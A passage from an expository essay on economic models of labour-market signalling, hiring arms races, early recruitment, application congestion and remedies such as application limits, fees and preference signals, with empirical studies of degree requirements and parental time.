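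Frankel and Kartik reach a similar condition for a market in which firms compete for workers and judge each worker's ability before deciding how much to invest in her. If β is 2, signalling is worthwhile when the standard deviation of ability divided by its mean exceeds √(2/σ). A stronger cost advantage, meaning a higher σ, lowers this threshold because signals waste less. When σ is 2, the threshold is 1, as in Hoppe and colleagues' two-sided market.

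The rule for large markets can fail in small ones. In one of Hoppe and colleagues' examples, the standard deviation is 95 per cent of the mean, so random matching is better in a large market. But sorting is better with fewer than ten pairs, because people in small markets spend less on competing.

Workers and firms may also disagree about signalling. If there are as many workers as firms, and workers' abilities are concentrated more towards the top of the range than in an even spread, every worker, including the ablest, prefers random matching. All the workers might then vote to abolish signalling, which would leave firms as a group worse off if firms' qualities are unequal enough.

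## Arms races from distrust, and where hiring resembles one

People often call competition for jobs an arms race. In the contests described so far, applicants signal because each of them gains by overtaking a rival. But two governments can end up in an arms race even when neither wants new weapons, because each suspects that the other is about to build some. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, worked out when suspicion alone is enough to cause this. They did not discuss jobs, so the applications to hiring below are not theirs.

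### A race that almost nobody wants

Two players decide at the same moment whether to build new weapons. The table gives one player's payoffs.

| | The other builds | The other does not build |
|---|---|---|
| She builds | −c | μ − c |
| She does not build | −d | 0 |

Here d is the loss from falling behind, μ is the gain from getting ahead, and c is a player's own cost of building, which may be political or moral as well as financial. Each player knows her own cost, but knows only the probability F(c) that the other player's cost is below c. Every player's cost is below d, so a player who is sure that the other will build also builds.

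If both costs lay between μ and d and everyone knew it, the game would be a stag hunt. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag together but each go after a rabbit if they doubt the others. It is an equilibrium for both players to build and also for neither to build, and both prefer the second. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by building, regardless of what the other does, although both would be better off if neither built.

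A player whose cost is below μ builds regardless. Such players are rare if μ is small, but the others have to allow for them. A player who thinks that the other will build with probability p should build if

c ≤ (1 − p)μ + pd

Suppose that d is 10, μ is 0.1 and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8. Only the 1.25 per cent of players with costs below 0.1 build regardless. Everyone can work this out, and a 1.25 per cent chance of losing 10 makes building worthwhile for anyone with a cost below 0.22. That raises the share who build to 2.8 per cent, which gives players with slightly higher costs a reason to build. In general, if everyone with a cost below c builds, so does everyone with a cost below

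0.1 + 1.2375c

| Round of reasoning | Players build if their cost is below | Share who build |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 1.25% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 2.8% |
| 5 | 1.09 | 13.6% |
| 10 | 3.97 | 49.6% |
| 13 | 7.90 | 98.7% |
| 14 | any cost | 100% |

After 14 further rounds, everyone builds. The players spend 4 each on average, and neither gets ahead. The rounds are steps in each player's reasoning before she makes her one decision, not stages of a build-up over years.

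Baliga and Sjöström's multiplier condition determines whether the contagion reaches everyone:

F(c)d ≥ c for every possible cost c

The left side is what an unarmed player expects to lose if everyone with a cost below c builds. If that is at least c, a player with cost c will build too, and the contagion continues. By their Theorem 1, if the condition holds, the only equilibrium is for everyone to build, however small μ is. Cutting μ to 0.001 in the example leaves only one player in 8,000 who builds regardless, yet the contagion still reaches everyone, in 34 rounds. Both players could refrain only if μ were exactly zero.

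If the condition fails and μ is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which some players refrain. Suppose F(c) is (c/8)², so that low costs are rare. About one player in 6,400 then builds whatever she expects the other to do. These players raise the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.1016, and it rises no further because hardly anyone has a cost between those values. Everyone building is still an equilibrium, since each player would build if she expected the other to, but fear of a few aggressive players no longer forces everyone to build.

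The distrust also has to be mutual. If one player's cost in the first example were public and above 0.22, there would be an equilibrium in which she did not build and the other player built only if he was one of the 1.25 per cent. Her cost is above 0.22 in 97 per cent of cases.

In *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) call this kind of outcome the Hobbesian trap. On their reading, Thomas Hobbes thought most people would keep the peace if they were sure others would, but that they cannot tell the few wicked people from the rest.

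### What talk can do

Suppose the players can exchange messages before they decide. Game theorists call these messages cheap talk because they are free and commit nobody to anything. It is not obvious that they could help, since every player wants the other to stay unarmed, whatever she intends to do herself, and so seems to have a reason to sound peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström prove that everyone would still build arms under the simplest honest arrangement, in which players with low costs say "hawk" and players with high costs say "dove".

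They found a less obvious equilibrium that does work, in which the toughest and the mildest players both say "dove" and those in the middle say "hawk". In the example with evenly spread costs and μ = 0.1, the toughest are the 15 per cent with costs below about 1.20, the middle group are the 7 per cent with costs between 1.20 and 1.72, and the mildest are everyone else. If both players say "hawk", neither builds. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both build. If both say "dove", the mildest stay unarmed and the toughest build.

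The table shows what three players can expect from each course of action.

| Her cost | Say "hawk" | Say "dove", then build | Say "dove", and build only if the other says "hawk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.47 | −0.42 | −1.53 |
| 1.5 | −1.40 | −1.42 | −1.59 |
| 5 | −4.67 | −4.92 | −1.82 |

The player with a cost of 0.5 says "dove", hoping to catch the other unarmed. The player with a cost of 5 also says "dove", and she does not build. She runs a 15 per cent risk of meeting a tough player and losing 10, but building would cost her 5 for certain. The player with a cost of 1.5 mainly wants to avoid being unarmed when the other builds. By saying "hawk" she learns what the other will do, and she avoids building if he is like her.

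The dovish message reassures mild players because players with intermediate costs don't send it. After both players send it, anyone with a cost below 1.68 would want to build, but nobody who sent it has a cost between 1.20 and 1.72, so the urge to build doesn't spread to the mild players.

Both players end up unarmed in 62 per cent of cases, whereas without talk they always arm. The figure rises to 85 per cent if μ is 0.01 and to 95 per cent if it is 0.001. Every type of player does better than without talk. But an unarmed mild player sometimes faces a tough one, and Baliga and Sjöström show that this is unavoidable. In any equilibrium where an arms race is not certain, the most aggressive players sometimes arm against an unarmed opponent, because they would never reveal their type. Baliga and Sjöström cite Hitler, who signed a naval accord with Britain in 1935 that he did not intend to respect.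 There are also equilibria in which everyone ignores the messages.

Visible restraint can reassure more reliably than words. The 2024 survey describes a game, based on work by Andrew Kydd, in which players first decide whether to mobilise, and a player who has not mobilised cannot attack. If aggressors are rare enough, some peaceful players choose not to mobilise. Two peaceful players then avoid war if at least one of them has not mobilised.

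### Two applicants for one post

Suppose two equally qualified applicants compete for one post, which has fixed pay and is worth V to each of them. Each can get an extra certificate at a cost of c. If only one has it, she gets the post. Otherwise the employer tosses a coin.

If neither gets the certificate, each can expect V/2. An applicant who gets it alone gains another V/2, and one who goes without it while her rival has it loses V/2. In the notation of the arms race, μ and d are both V/2, and the condition for signalling becomes

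c ≤ (1 − p)V/2 + pV/2 = V/2

The probability p has dropped out, so she gets the certificate whenever it costs less than half the value of the post, whatever she thinks her rival will do. Say the post is worth 40,000 euros and the certificate costs 12,000. If her rival has no certificate, getting one raises her expected payoff from 20,000 to 28,000. If he has one, it rises from 0 to 8,000. Both applicants therefore get certificates and expect 8,000 each, when each would expect 20,000 if neither had one.

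This is a prisoner's dilemma, which Baliga and Sjöström set aside, noting that if μ is at least as large as d, everyone builds and the analysis is "trivial". The race does not depend on distrust. An applicant who trusted her rival completely to go without the certificate would still get one herself, because she would gain 8,000 euros from it either way. Talk cannot end the race either, since a message can change only what she expects her rival to do. In Hopkins's tournament, too, workers know exactly what every rival will send and still signal too much. Only a change in the payoffs, such as an enforceable limit on signalling, would stop them.

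Luck does not change this. If the certificate raised the chance of beating a rival without one to 70 per cent instead of 100, μ and d would both be 0.2V. One of the two must get the post, so one applicant's gain in probability equals the other's loss.

#### When most applicants succeed

The result is different with more applicants and more posts. Suppose all the posts are equally good, and employers hire applicants with certificates first and choose at random between applicants who look the same. If nobody else has a certificate, getting one raises an applicant's chance of a post from average to certain, so it is worth V times the share of applicants who fail to get a post. If everyone else has one, going without it cuts that chance from average to zero, so the certificate is worth V times the share who succeed.

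| Applicants | Posts | Value of a certificate if nobody else has one | Value if everyone else has one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50V | 0.50V |
| 100 | 18 | 0.82V | 0.18V |
| 100 | 80 | 0.20V | 0.80V |

With 80 posts for 100 applicants, a certificate that costs half the value of a post is worth getting only if enough others get it. The applicants would all prefer that nobody got one, but each might get one for fear of losing out to those who do. This is a stag hunt, so an agreement not to get the certificate could last without enforcement if applicants trusted each other to keep it.

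With 18 posts, the same certificate is worth getting if nobody else has one but not if everybody does. The French contest of 2023, in which 18 per cent of candidates succeeded, is closer to this case. Applicants who expect their rivals to signal then have less reason to signal themselves, the opposite of what happens in an arms race from distrust. This situation resembles the game of chicken, in which, according to the Baliga and Sjöström survey, showing toughness can make the opponent back down.

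These figures are based on the assumptions that applicants are equally able and that the signal is a single yes-or-no choice. Even so, they suggest that fear of rivals drives applicants mainly where most of them will find a place, and much less where jobs are very scarce, which is what people usually picture when they talk about an arms race for jobs.

### Employers who recruit too early

The distrust model fits some employers better than it fits applicants. *Jumping the Gun* (Roth and Xing, 1994) described several dozen markets, mostly for new professionals, in which hiring dates moved earlier from year to year until employers could hardly tell candidates apart. Economists call this unravelling. By 1944, American hospitals were hiring medical students as interns two years before they graduated.

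Federal judges in the United States compete in the same way for law clerks, whose salaries are fixed. In the 1950s judges hired students at the end of their third and last year of law school. By the end of the 1980s many made offers in February or March of the second year, and some in January. Some of these were exploding offers, which expired unless the student accepted before the phone call ended. Judges on both sides of the debate over reform agreed that hiring so early was a problem, because they had to choose without seeing most of a student's grades or legal writing.

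For 1990, judges in most of the federal circuits adopted some form of ban on making offers before noon on 1 May. As the day approached, judges who meant to comply grew anxious. A few gave in and phoned early, which led students to call their preferred judges before the deadline. By 12:15 the bidding in the Washington circuit was practically over. Of 65 judges who answered a survey afterwards, 52 said that some applicants they had wanted to interview had a clerkship before noon. There was no agreed date for 1991.

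Fear does not explain all of this apparent contagion. Alex Kozinski, an appeals court judge who opposed the reforms, argued that uniform dates would take away "a very important bargaining tool" from less prestigious judges, who could attract good students by making offers early. Such a judge gains by moving first even if everyone else waits.

Roth and Xing built an example that contains both motives. Three firms each want to hire one worker. Every worker values the firms at 10, 9 and 1. The best worker is worth 4 to any firm, the second best 2 and the third 1. Before graduation nobody knows who will be best, but the front-runner has a two-thirds chance of being best and a one-sixth chance each of being second or third.

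If all three firms wait, the second-ranked firm gets the second-best worker, worth 2. If it makes the front-runner an early offer, it expects 3.17. She accepts, because a guaranteed 9 is better than the 8.33 she expects from waiting. The top firm would get the best worker, worth 4, if everyone waited. But if it waits while its rival hires the front-runner, it expects only 2.67, so it does better to make her an early offer itself and expect 3.17.

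The top firm's payoffs fit the arms-race table, with hiring early in place of building. It gains nothing by going first, since it would get the best worker anyway, so μ is zero. Choosing early lowers its payoff by 0.83, the value of the information it gives up, and being left behind lowers it by 1.33. It therefore prefers to wait and hires early only in self-defence. The second-ranked firm is the aggressor and does not act out of fear. The top firm knows this, so the example doesn't depend on uncertainty about anyone's motives.

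An agreed date might help if every employer were like the top firm and needed only to know that the others would wait. It would not stop a firm that gains by breaking the agreement, which may be why the judges' agreements kept failing.

#### Fear as an amplifier

*Strategic complementarities and unraveling in matching markets* (Echenique and Pereyra, 2016) models hospitals that hire early because others might. There are equal numbers of hospitals and doctors, each with a quality rank, and the output of a match is the product of the two ranks. In the early period nobody knows the ranks, so pairs form at random. In the late period everybody knows them, and the best remaining hospital gets the best remaining doctor.

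A pair that matches early harms those who wait. If an average hospital has already hired the best doctor, the best hospital has to take somebody else. With 20 hospitals, one that waits can expect a payoff of 143.5 if all the others wait and 110.25 if they all hire early, the same as if it hired early itself. Waiting is therefore never worse for a patient hospital. Early hiring starts to spread because hospitals differ in patience and each knows only its own. Each values a late match at some fraction of an equally good early one, and in the main version these fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

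The paper proves that in any symmetric equilibrium a hospital hires early with a probability of at least three quarters. Its formulas allow a more precise reading of this result, which at first looks like strong support for the role of fear.

| Hospitals | Share who hire early if all the others wait | Share who hire early in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79% | 100% |
| 20 | 77% | 85% |
| Very many | 75% | 75% |

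In Echenique and Pereyra's model, most early hiring comes from impatience, which the model assumes. Fear of what others will do adds 21 percentage points in a market of ten hospitals, 8 in a market of twenty and nothing in a very large one, where one more early pair makes little difference to those who wait. With twenty hospitals, everyone hiring early is also an equilibrium, but an unstable one. The assumed impatience is extreme, since half of the hospitals value a late match at less than half of an early one. In Baliga and Sjöström's example, by contrast, 1.25 per cent of players were enough to set off everyone else. Echenique and Pereyra's model therefore gives good reason to think that fear can amplify early hiring in small markets, but weaker reason to think that fear can cause it.

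Echenique and Pereyra cite some direct evidence of the fear, a study by Wetz and colleagues of American medical residencies in 2007, more than half a century after a central matching system began. In the seven specialties studied, hospitals offered 15.7 per cent of first-year positions outside the system. The researchers attributed the early contracts to hospitals' concern about losing candidates to other hospitals that hired outside it.

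#### Hiring early to hide a good worker

Employers can also hire too early even when they aren't worried about when their rivals will hire. In *Unraveling and Inefficient Matching*, Vohra (2020) observes that corporate law firms and investment banks hire students very early, although good students seem plentiful, and attributes this to poaching. If a less prestigious firm interviews late, it can identify a worker who is probably very good, but a more prestigious firm may then lure her away. If it hires early, when interviews reveal little, the more prestigious firm cannot be sure that she is worth taking.

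In Vohra's model the prestigious firm never hires early, so the weaker firm need not worry that its rival will hire first. Without poaching, both firms would wait, because there are enough good workers for both. An agreed hiring date does not solve the problem and can make matches worse, since the weaker firm still wants to protect itself from poaching. When rivals can observe workers' performance very clearly, early hiring disappears, but the weaker firm deliberately hires someone unlikely to be high quality so that nobody will want to poach them.

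Whether an agreed hiring date works depends on which of the three explanations is right. It should work if every employer would rather wait and only needs reassurance that the others will too. If some employers gain by going first, somebody has to enforce the date. If employers want to hide good workers from poachers, they will still have that motive even when the date is enforced.

American law firms and finance companies are still moving their recruiting earlier. Iverson writes in *The Accelerated Law School Hiring Cycle Hurts Our Profession* that law students now sign contracts for their first two summers before they have taken an exam. In August 2026 the American Bar Association's policymaking body approved a resolution from law students seeking relief from early recruitment by large firms, according to Law360's *ABA To Assess Aggressive BigLaw Campus Recruitment*.

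Private equity firms hire junior bankers away from the banks that train them. *Citi shortens its analyst program to two years* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a finding by the search firm Odyssey Search Partners that in 2010 these firms typically began recruiting bankers about 11 months into the job, and that by 2024 they began less than a month in. Poaching in Vohra's sense is unlikely to explain that change, because a firm that interviews people in their first month learns almost nothing from their work. A race among the private equity firms fits better, though the dates alone cannot show whether the firms fear one another or each simply wants the first pick.

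The banks have responded by putting pressure on their own recruits. In 2025 JPMorgan told new graduates that it would fire anyone who accepted a job elsewhere in their first 18 months, and in October 2026 Citi cut its analyst training programme from three years to two so that analysts would be promoted sooner. These measures make an early offer less attractive to junior bankers, but they give a private equity firm no assurance that its competitors will wait.

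## Congestion from too many applications

Employers who recruit early know little about the candidates, but those who wait may receive more applications than they can read and may interview people who have already accepted other jobs. Economists call a market congested when employers don't have enough time for all the reading and interviewing.

Congestion comes from the number of applications, and would arise even if all applicants were equally able. It is a separate harm from the wasteful signalling described earlier, which comes from applicants trying to look abler than their rivals. An applicant deciding whether to send one more application weighs the trouble of sending it against her chance of getting the job. She ignores the time the employer will spend on it and the chance it takes away from other applicants. These effects on others are the congestion externality.

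### A model of applying and screening

*Managing Congestion in Matching Markets* (Arnosti, Johari and Kanoria, 2021) models a large market with r applicants for every job. Each applicant chooses how many applications to send, m on average, at a cost of cₐ each. She suits any given job with probability β, but nobody knows whether she does until the employer screens her at a cost of cₛ. A filled job is worth 1 to the worker and 1 to the employer, and pay is fixed.

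When its advertisement closes, an employer screens applicants one at a time and offers the job to the first suitable one. All jobs are equally good, so an applicant accepts the first offer she gets. Other employers cannot see that she has taken a job, so some of them will pay to screen her and make her an offer, which she turns down, before moving on to the next application.

Let p be the chance that an application brings an offer. An applicant who sends m applications gets a job with probability 1 − e^(−mp), so her payoff is

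1 − e^(−mp) − cₐm

She does best when one more application adds as much to her chances as it costs, which means

p e^(−mp) = cₐ

Let q be the chance that a suitable applicant is still available. Screening one applicant leads to a hire with probability βq, so an employer will screen only if βq is at least cₛ.

If everybody sends more applications, each one faces more rivals and p falls. Each applicant also gets more offers, of which she can accept only one, so q falls too. Since mp is the average number of offers per applicant,

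q = (1 − e^(−mp)) / mp

Arnosti and colleagues prove that exactly one equilibrium exists, in which applicants and employers respond as well as they can to the p and q that their choices produce.

### Twice as many applicants as jobs

Suppose there are two applicants per job, half of all applicants suit any given job, an application costs 0.01 and screening costs 0.1. Nearly every job is filled, so about half the applicants get no job. This means e^(−mp) is about one half, and the applicant's condition then gives p ≈ 0.02 and m ≈ 35.

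Each employer therefore receives about 69 applications. About 72 per cent of offers succeed, so an employer screens fewer than three applicants on average before hiring one and never opens the other 66. An applicant spends 0.35 on applying for a 50 per cent chance of a job worth 1, so her expected net gain is 0.15.

Cheaper applications would not help her. If the cost fell to 0.001, each applicant would send 347 applications, each employer would receive 693, and the applicant would still be left with 0.15. Arnosti and colleagues show that when applicants outnumber jobs and every employer is willing to screen, an applicant's payoff is at most

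(1/r) × (1 − (r − 1) ln(r/(r − 1)))

This limit does not depend on the cost of applying. With five people competing for each job, applicants keep at most 11 per cent of what the jobs are worth to them and spend the rest on applying.

### More jobs than applicants

Now suppose there are four applicants for every five jobs. If an application costs 0.01, each applicant sends about 12, and 96 per cent of them find jobs. Applicants keep 0.84 each and employers 0.25.

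Here, lower application costs hurt employers instead. At a cost of 0.001, applicants send 35 applications each and get about five offers. They can accept only one, so about four offers in five fail. Since only half the applicants are suitable, about one screening in ten leads to a hire. Ten screenings cost 1, the full value of a hire, so employers as a group gain nothing, and about 15 per cent leave without screening anybody. Applicants do slightly better than before, at 0.96.

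Arnosti and colleagues cite John Horton's study of oDesk, an online market for freelance work. The best workers there were often too busy to accept invitations, and employers were much less likely to fill a job at all after a worker turned them down.

Applications per vacancy are therefore a poor measure of how scarce jobs are. A job in this last market attracts 28 applications, though there are more jobs than applicants. The French posts of 2023 attracted 31 applications each, but there were five candidates per post, who sent about six applications each. The number of applications can rise because there are more applicants or because the same applicants apply more often. According to *The 2026 Econ Recruitment Landscape and Challenges for Academic Recruiters*, an article from the economists' job board INOMICS, applicants now use AI to flood recruiters with applications, many of lower quality.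 The article also describes a surplus of labour, so both causes may be at work. Telling them apart requires knowing how many different people are applying, which an employer cannot learn from its own applications alone.

### Limiting applications

The table shows what happens in the two markets if a platform limits how many applications each person can send. An application costs 0.01 in the first and 0.001 in the second.

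| Limit per applicant | Applications per job | Applicant's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two applicants per job** | | | |
| None | 69 | 0.153 | 0.723 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.400 | 0.722 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.437 | 0.707 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.276 | 0.437 |
| **Four applicants for five jobs** | | | |
| None | 28 | 0.958 | 0 |
| 15 | 12 | 0.964 | 0.168 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.924 | 0.312 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.788 | 0.382 |

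In the first market, a limit of five nearly triples the applicants' payoff and leaves employers almost as well off, because it mostly removes applications that nobody would have read. Arnosti and colleagues prove that when applying takes little effort, the right limit brings applicants' payoff close to its maximum, which is 0.5 here. In the second market, a limit of 15 helps both sides. Applicants save a little effort, and employers meet fewer people who have already taken a job. Whenever screening costs have driven some employers out of the market, some limit makes both sides better off (Theorem 5).

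Employers and applicants usually want different application limits, but the conflict seems mild. For all the parameter values that Arnosti and colleagues plotted, a single limit could give each side at least three quarters of what it would get from its preferred limit. They conjecture that this is always possible. Their main results still held when applicants differed in skill, although a limit could then affect only the strong applicants or only the weak ones. Kanoria and Saban's *Facilitating the search for partners on matching platforms* (2017) likewise finds that restricting what people can see or do can raise welfare, even when screening takes little effort.

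A limit on applications needs somebody to enforce it across the whole market. A single employer cannot stop people from applying elsewhere, and a platform cannot enforce one if applicants can open several accounts.

### Charging for applications

A fee also reduces the number of applications, and employers do as well under a suitable fee as under a limit, but applicants can do much worse. To bring the first market down to five applications each, a fee would have to raise the cost of an application from 0.01 to about 0.068. Applicants would then keep 0.145, slightly less than the 0.153 they had with no rule, because the fees would exceed what they gained from competing less. Arnosti and colleagues prove that raising the cost never helps applicants in their model (Theorem 6), unless they get the money back or the extra work makes screening cheaper. If the platform in this example shared the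 fees equally among applicants, they would have 0.437, the same as under the limit.

A platform's owners may still prefer fees because they bring in revenue. Elance and oDesk used to limit how many applications a freelancer could send. They merged to form Upwork, which later began charging for applications.

Zha (2021), in *The separation of market and price in some free competitions*, proposes that ordinary employers charge too, each setting its own price. Zha replies to the objection that this would shut out poor applicants by arguing that they would still find or borrow the money for jobs that suited them, and would give up only applications with little chance of success. That reply does not hold in the market above, where every application has the same chance. An applicant who found the fee half as burdensome as the others did would send nine applications to their five, and would have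 a 71 per cent chance of a job, against 49 per cent for everybody else.

Charges can also divide applicants in ways that are hard to foresee. *Discrete Choice under Congestion* (2026) simulates higher rents at oversubscribed Cambridge colleges. As applicants moved between colleges in response, the median man lost the equivalent of £98.27 and the median woman gained £27.59. Unlike an application fee, applicants pay rent only if they get a place.

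### An experiment in Toulouse

The best direct evidence on application limits and costs comes from Magnac and He (2020), in *Application Costs and Congestion in Matching Markets*. In May 2013 they ran an experiment with 129 students applying to seven master's programmes at the Toulouse School of Economics. The students ranked programmes, the programme directors ranked students, and an algorithm matched them.

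Each student submitted a list of programmes under each of several rules, knowing that the school would use one of these lists for the real admissions. Under one rule she could rank all seven programmes freely, and under another she could rank at most four. Under a third she could rank three freely but had to write a motivation letter for each further programme. The directors ranked the students without seeing these lists.

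| Rule | Programmes per student | Candidates per programme | Students unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 4.1 | 75 | 0 |
| At most four | 3.4 | 62 | 0 |
| Letters after the third | 3.2 | 59 | 1 |

The counts leave out programmes that a student had said she would not attend or did not qualify for. The limit cut the directors' reading by 17 per cent and the letters cut it by 22 per cent, but they hardly changed who went where. Under every rule, 85 per cent of students got their first choice. The limit changed the result for three students and the letters for four, and most of these students were worse off.

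Magnac and He then estimated the students' preferences and simulated stricter rules. Limiting each student to three applications cut the number of candidates per place from 4.2 to 2.6 with almost no harm to the matches. A limit of one left four or five students without a place, and in about 30 cases a student and a programme would both have preferred each other to the match they got. A tiny cost for every application after the first halved the number of applications programmes had to read and left the matches unchanged, because students skipped applications that were very unlikely to matter. That last result assumes that students calculate their chances exactly, which the real students did not fully do.

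Toulouse was also an easy market, with 142 places for 129 students. The school had guaranteed that everyone could stay, and the students' tastes varied a lot. The experiment shows that a mild limit can save employers' time without making the matches much worse, but not how much effort a limit would save applicants competing for scarce jobs.

### Saying which job you want

When applying is hard work, an application is evidence that the applicant is interested. Weinberg and Zou (2016), in *Signal to noise in matching markets*, show that making applications easier weakens this evidence, and that both sides can lose if applicants have no other way to show interest. One remedy is to give each applicant one or two messages that mean only "I am especially interested in you". Unlike Spence's signals, these are free and reveal what an applicant wants rather than how able she is. Employers can believe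 them because each applicant has so few to send.

Coles, Kushnir and Niederle (2010), in *Preference Signaling in Matching Markets*, explain the benefit of signalling with an example of two firms and two workers. Preferences are random and private, and each firm can make only one offer. Without signals, each firm makes an offer to its favourite worker. Half the time both choose the same person, so on average 1.5 jobs are filled.

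Now suppose each worker sends one signal to the firm she prefers. If a firm hears only from its second choice, its favourite must have signalled to the other firm, which will probably make her an offer that she will accept. The firm therefore does better to make its offer to its second choice. If both firms reason this way, they fill an average of 1.75 jobs between them.

The workers gain, but the firms may not. If a first choice is worth 1 to either side and a second choice 0.6, signals raise a worker's expected payoff from 0.65 to 0.825 and a firm's from 0.75 to 0.775. If a second choice is worth only 0.4, signals lower a firm's payoff from 0.75 to 0.725, because each firm that responds to a signal makes it harder for the other to get its favourite. Coles and colleagues prove that with random preferences and any number of workers and firms, signals increase the number of jobs filled and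 make workers better off, while firms can gain or lose.

Economists have used a signalling system in their own job market since 2006. Departments typically interview about twenty candidates out of hundreds and have to guess which of them would accept an offer. In mid-November, each candidate can name up to two employers, and the American Economic Association privately passes on these signals. Its job market committee, Roth, Cawley and colleagues, advised candidates that a signal seemed to improve their chance of an interview at departments ranked the same as or below those that would have interviewed them anyway. APSA's *eJobs Job Market Signaling* describes a similar scheme for political scientists.

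The evidence that a signal helps its sender is only suggestive. Even if signals do help, a sender may gain an interview at another candidate's expense, so signalling could help everyone who uses it well without filling any more jobs.

#### How signals of interest can backfire

Kushnir (2013), in *Harmful Signaling in Matching Markets*, shows that signals can even leave jobs empty. In his model, nearly all workers rank the firms in the same order, and the firms know this. Suppose there are three firms and three workers, and the firms all rank the workers the same way. Without signals, the top firm makes an offer to the best worker, the second firm to the second best and the third firm to the third best. All three workers accept, so every job is filled.

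Suppose now that workers can signal, and that the best worker happens to prefer the third firm. She signals this to the firm, and it makes her an offer. The top firm expected a signal from her, so when none comes it concludes that she has gone elsewhere and makes an offer to the second-best worker. The second firm, which has a signal from the second-best worker and doesn't expect the top firm to pursue her, makes her an offer too. She takes the top firm's job, the second firm hires nobody, and the third worker gets no offer.

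Kushnir proves that, under a technical condition, signalling reduces the expected number of jobs filled if at least three firms respond to some worker's signal. The reduction can be very small, though. If one worker in twenty has unusual tastes, and those tastes are equally likely to rank the firms in any order, the three-firm market makes one fewer match about once in sixty times. In Coles and colleagues' example, signals fill an extra job one time in four. The second firm and the third worker could also find each other in a later round of hiring. The AEA's *ASSA 2026 Job Market Information* lists such a round, the Job Market Scramble, alongside the signals.

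The two results differ mainly because of how much firms can guess about candidates' preferences without signals. If candidates' tastes vary a lot, firms need signals to tell who would come. If nearly all candidates rank jobs in the same order, firms can already work out whom to approach, so signals add little and can disrupt a division of candidates among firms that was working. Candidates for academic posts probably fall between the two models, because they agree a good deal about which departments are best but also care about where they live.

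## Evidence that competition raises signals

Hopkins predicts that when good jobs become scarcer and pay is fixed, able workers will signal more and less able workers will signal less. The fair test described earlier would compare equally able people in good and bad job markets. The studies below instead use less exact evidence, such as job advertisements, parents' diaries, family savings and lawyers' working hours. Most of them show only average changes, so the prediction about less able workers is harder to test.

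### What employers ask for in a recession

In *Upskilling*, Modestino, Shoag and Ballance (2020) studied 36.2 million American job advertisements from 2007, 2010 and 2012. Between 2007 and 2010, unemployment in the average state rose from 4.4 to 9.1 per cent. Over the same period, the share of advertisements asking for at least a bachelor's degree rose from 13 to 22 per cent, and the share asking for four or more years of experience rose from 8 to 14 per cent. Economists and journalists use the term "degree inflation" when employers ask for a higher degree although the work has not changed.

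Employers may ask for higher qualifications when they can get them. The head of one recruitment firm called the recession "a wonderful opportunity to acquire top talent". To test this explanation, Modestino and colleagues compared states. Within the same detailed occupation, each additional percentage point of unemployment was associated with a 0.64-point rise in the share of advertisements asking for a degree and a 0.84-point rise in the share asking for experience. Recessions also change which firms are hiring, so they repeated the comparison within the same job title, employer and state. Both increases were still about half a point.

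The best test by Modestino and colleagues uses the return of American soldiers from Iraq and Afghanistan. The withdrawal began in 2009 and added between 200,000 and 300,000 veterans a year to the labour force. Many went into a few occupations, such as policing and aircraft maintenance. Because veterans may choose to live where there are jobs, they predicted each state's inflow from the number of veterans who originally came from there. Where the predicted inflow was one standard deviation larger, the share of advertisements asking for a degree rose by about 1.6 percentage points more, and so did the share asking for experience. A recession might lead firms to reorganise their work, but the end of a war abroad is unlikely to have done so in just these states and occupations. Employers therefore seem to have raised their requirements because more people were available. The result comes mostly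 from the occupations that veterans enter, and it may not hold elsewhere.

Modestino and colleagues attribute only 18 per cent of the increase in degree requirements between 2007 and 2010, and 25 per cent of the increase in experience requirements, to the extra job seekers. Their simpler comparisons of states give higher figures, up to 30 per cent for degrees and nearly 50 per cent for experience. Much of the rest may come from changes in the jobs themselves. Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn, who used the same collection of advertisements, found that local slumps raised requirements persistently, apparently because firms adopted new technology and equipment that needed more skilled workers.

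If scarce jobs were the main cause, requirements should fall again once jobs return. Between 2010 and 2012, unemployment in the average state fell by 1.5 percentage points, but the share of advertisements asking for a degree kept rising, to 25 per cent. Experience requirements began to fall, at least among advertisements that named the employer, from 22.6 to 21.3 per cent. In a longer national series from Modestino and colleagues, which runs to 2014, both requirements fall as the job market recovers, and their 2016 paper *Downskilling* gives more evidence of this. So some of the rise was temporary, though degree requirements seem to have been slower to fall than experience requirements.

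These findings fit Hopkins's tough market, where every job requires a higher signal. But a job's requirement can rise without anyone studying more, because graduates who would once have found better work take jobs that used to go to people without degrees. The advertisements also leave open whether pay is fixed or flexible. In the earlier example with flexible pay and a useless signal, a job of quality s requires a signal of 0.816 s^1.5 in the easy market and 0.707 s in the tough one. The requirement is therefore higher in the tough market for every job of quality below 0.75, even though every worker signals less. It falls only for the best quarter of jobs, so testing one model against the other would require data on those jobs.

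### Parents and university places

Time diaries show how much effort people put in, which job advertisements can't, since they show only what employers want. *The Rug Rat Race* (Ramey and Ramey, 2009) uses 12 American surveys, spread over four decades, in which parents recorded how they spent their days. Time spent on childcare fell for three decades and then began to rise sharply in the mid-1990s, especially among parents with college degrees. Those parents' earnings were also rising, so they gave up more pay for each hour at home than before.

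Ramey and Ramey explain the change by competition for places at good colleges, since the number of students heading for college surged at about the same time. In their model, college-educated parents are better at preparing children for admission, so it takes them less effort, just as signalling takes able workers less effort. When good places are plentiful, the last ones go to children of less educated parents, and competition among those families is fairly mild. When places are scarce, more of the competition is between college-educated parents, who will put in many more hours before a place stops being worth the effort. In Hopkins's model, the entry signal rises for a similar reason when jobs are cut.

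The main evidence for this account is a comparison with Canada. According to Education Week (2010), competition for university places was steadier and less intense there, and Canadian parents spent no more time with their children than in the 1980s. In the United States, much of the increase was in time with older children, which fits preparation for college better than it fits a growing interest in babies. Ramey and Ramey also compared trends across American racial groups.

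A change in parents' tastes could still be responsible, but only if it happened on one side of the border and not the other. That is possible, since the comparison covers only two countries, which differ in many other ways. Valerie Ramey said that none of their evidence was "bulletproof", though it all pointed in the same direction. She also accepted that the extra time might benefit society, for instance by making children better citizens. In that case some of it would be a useful investment, but the study can't show how much.

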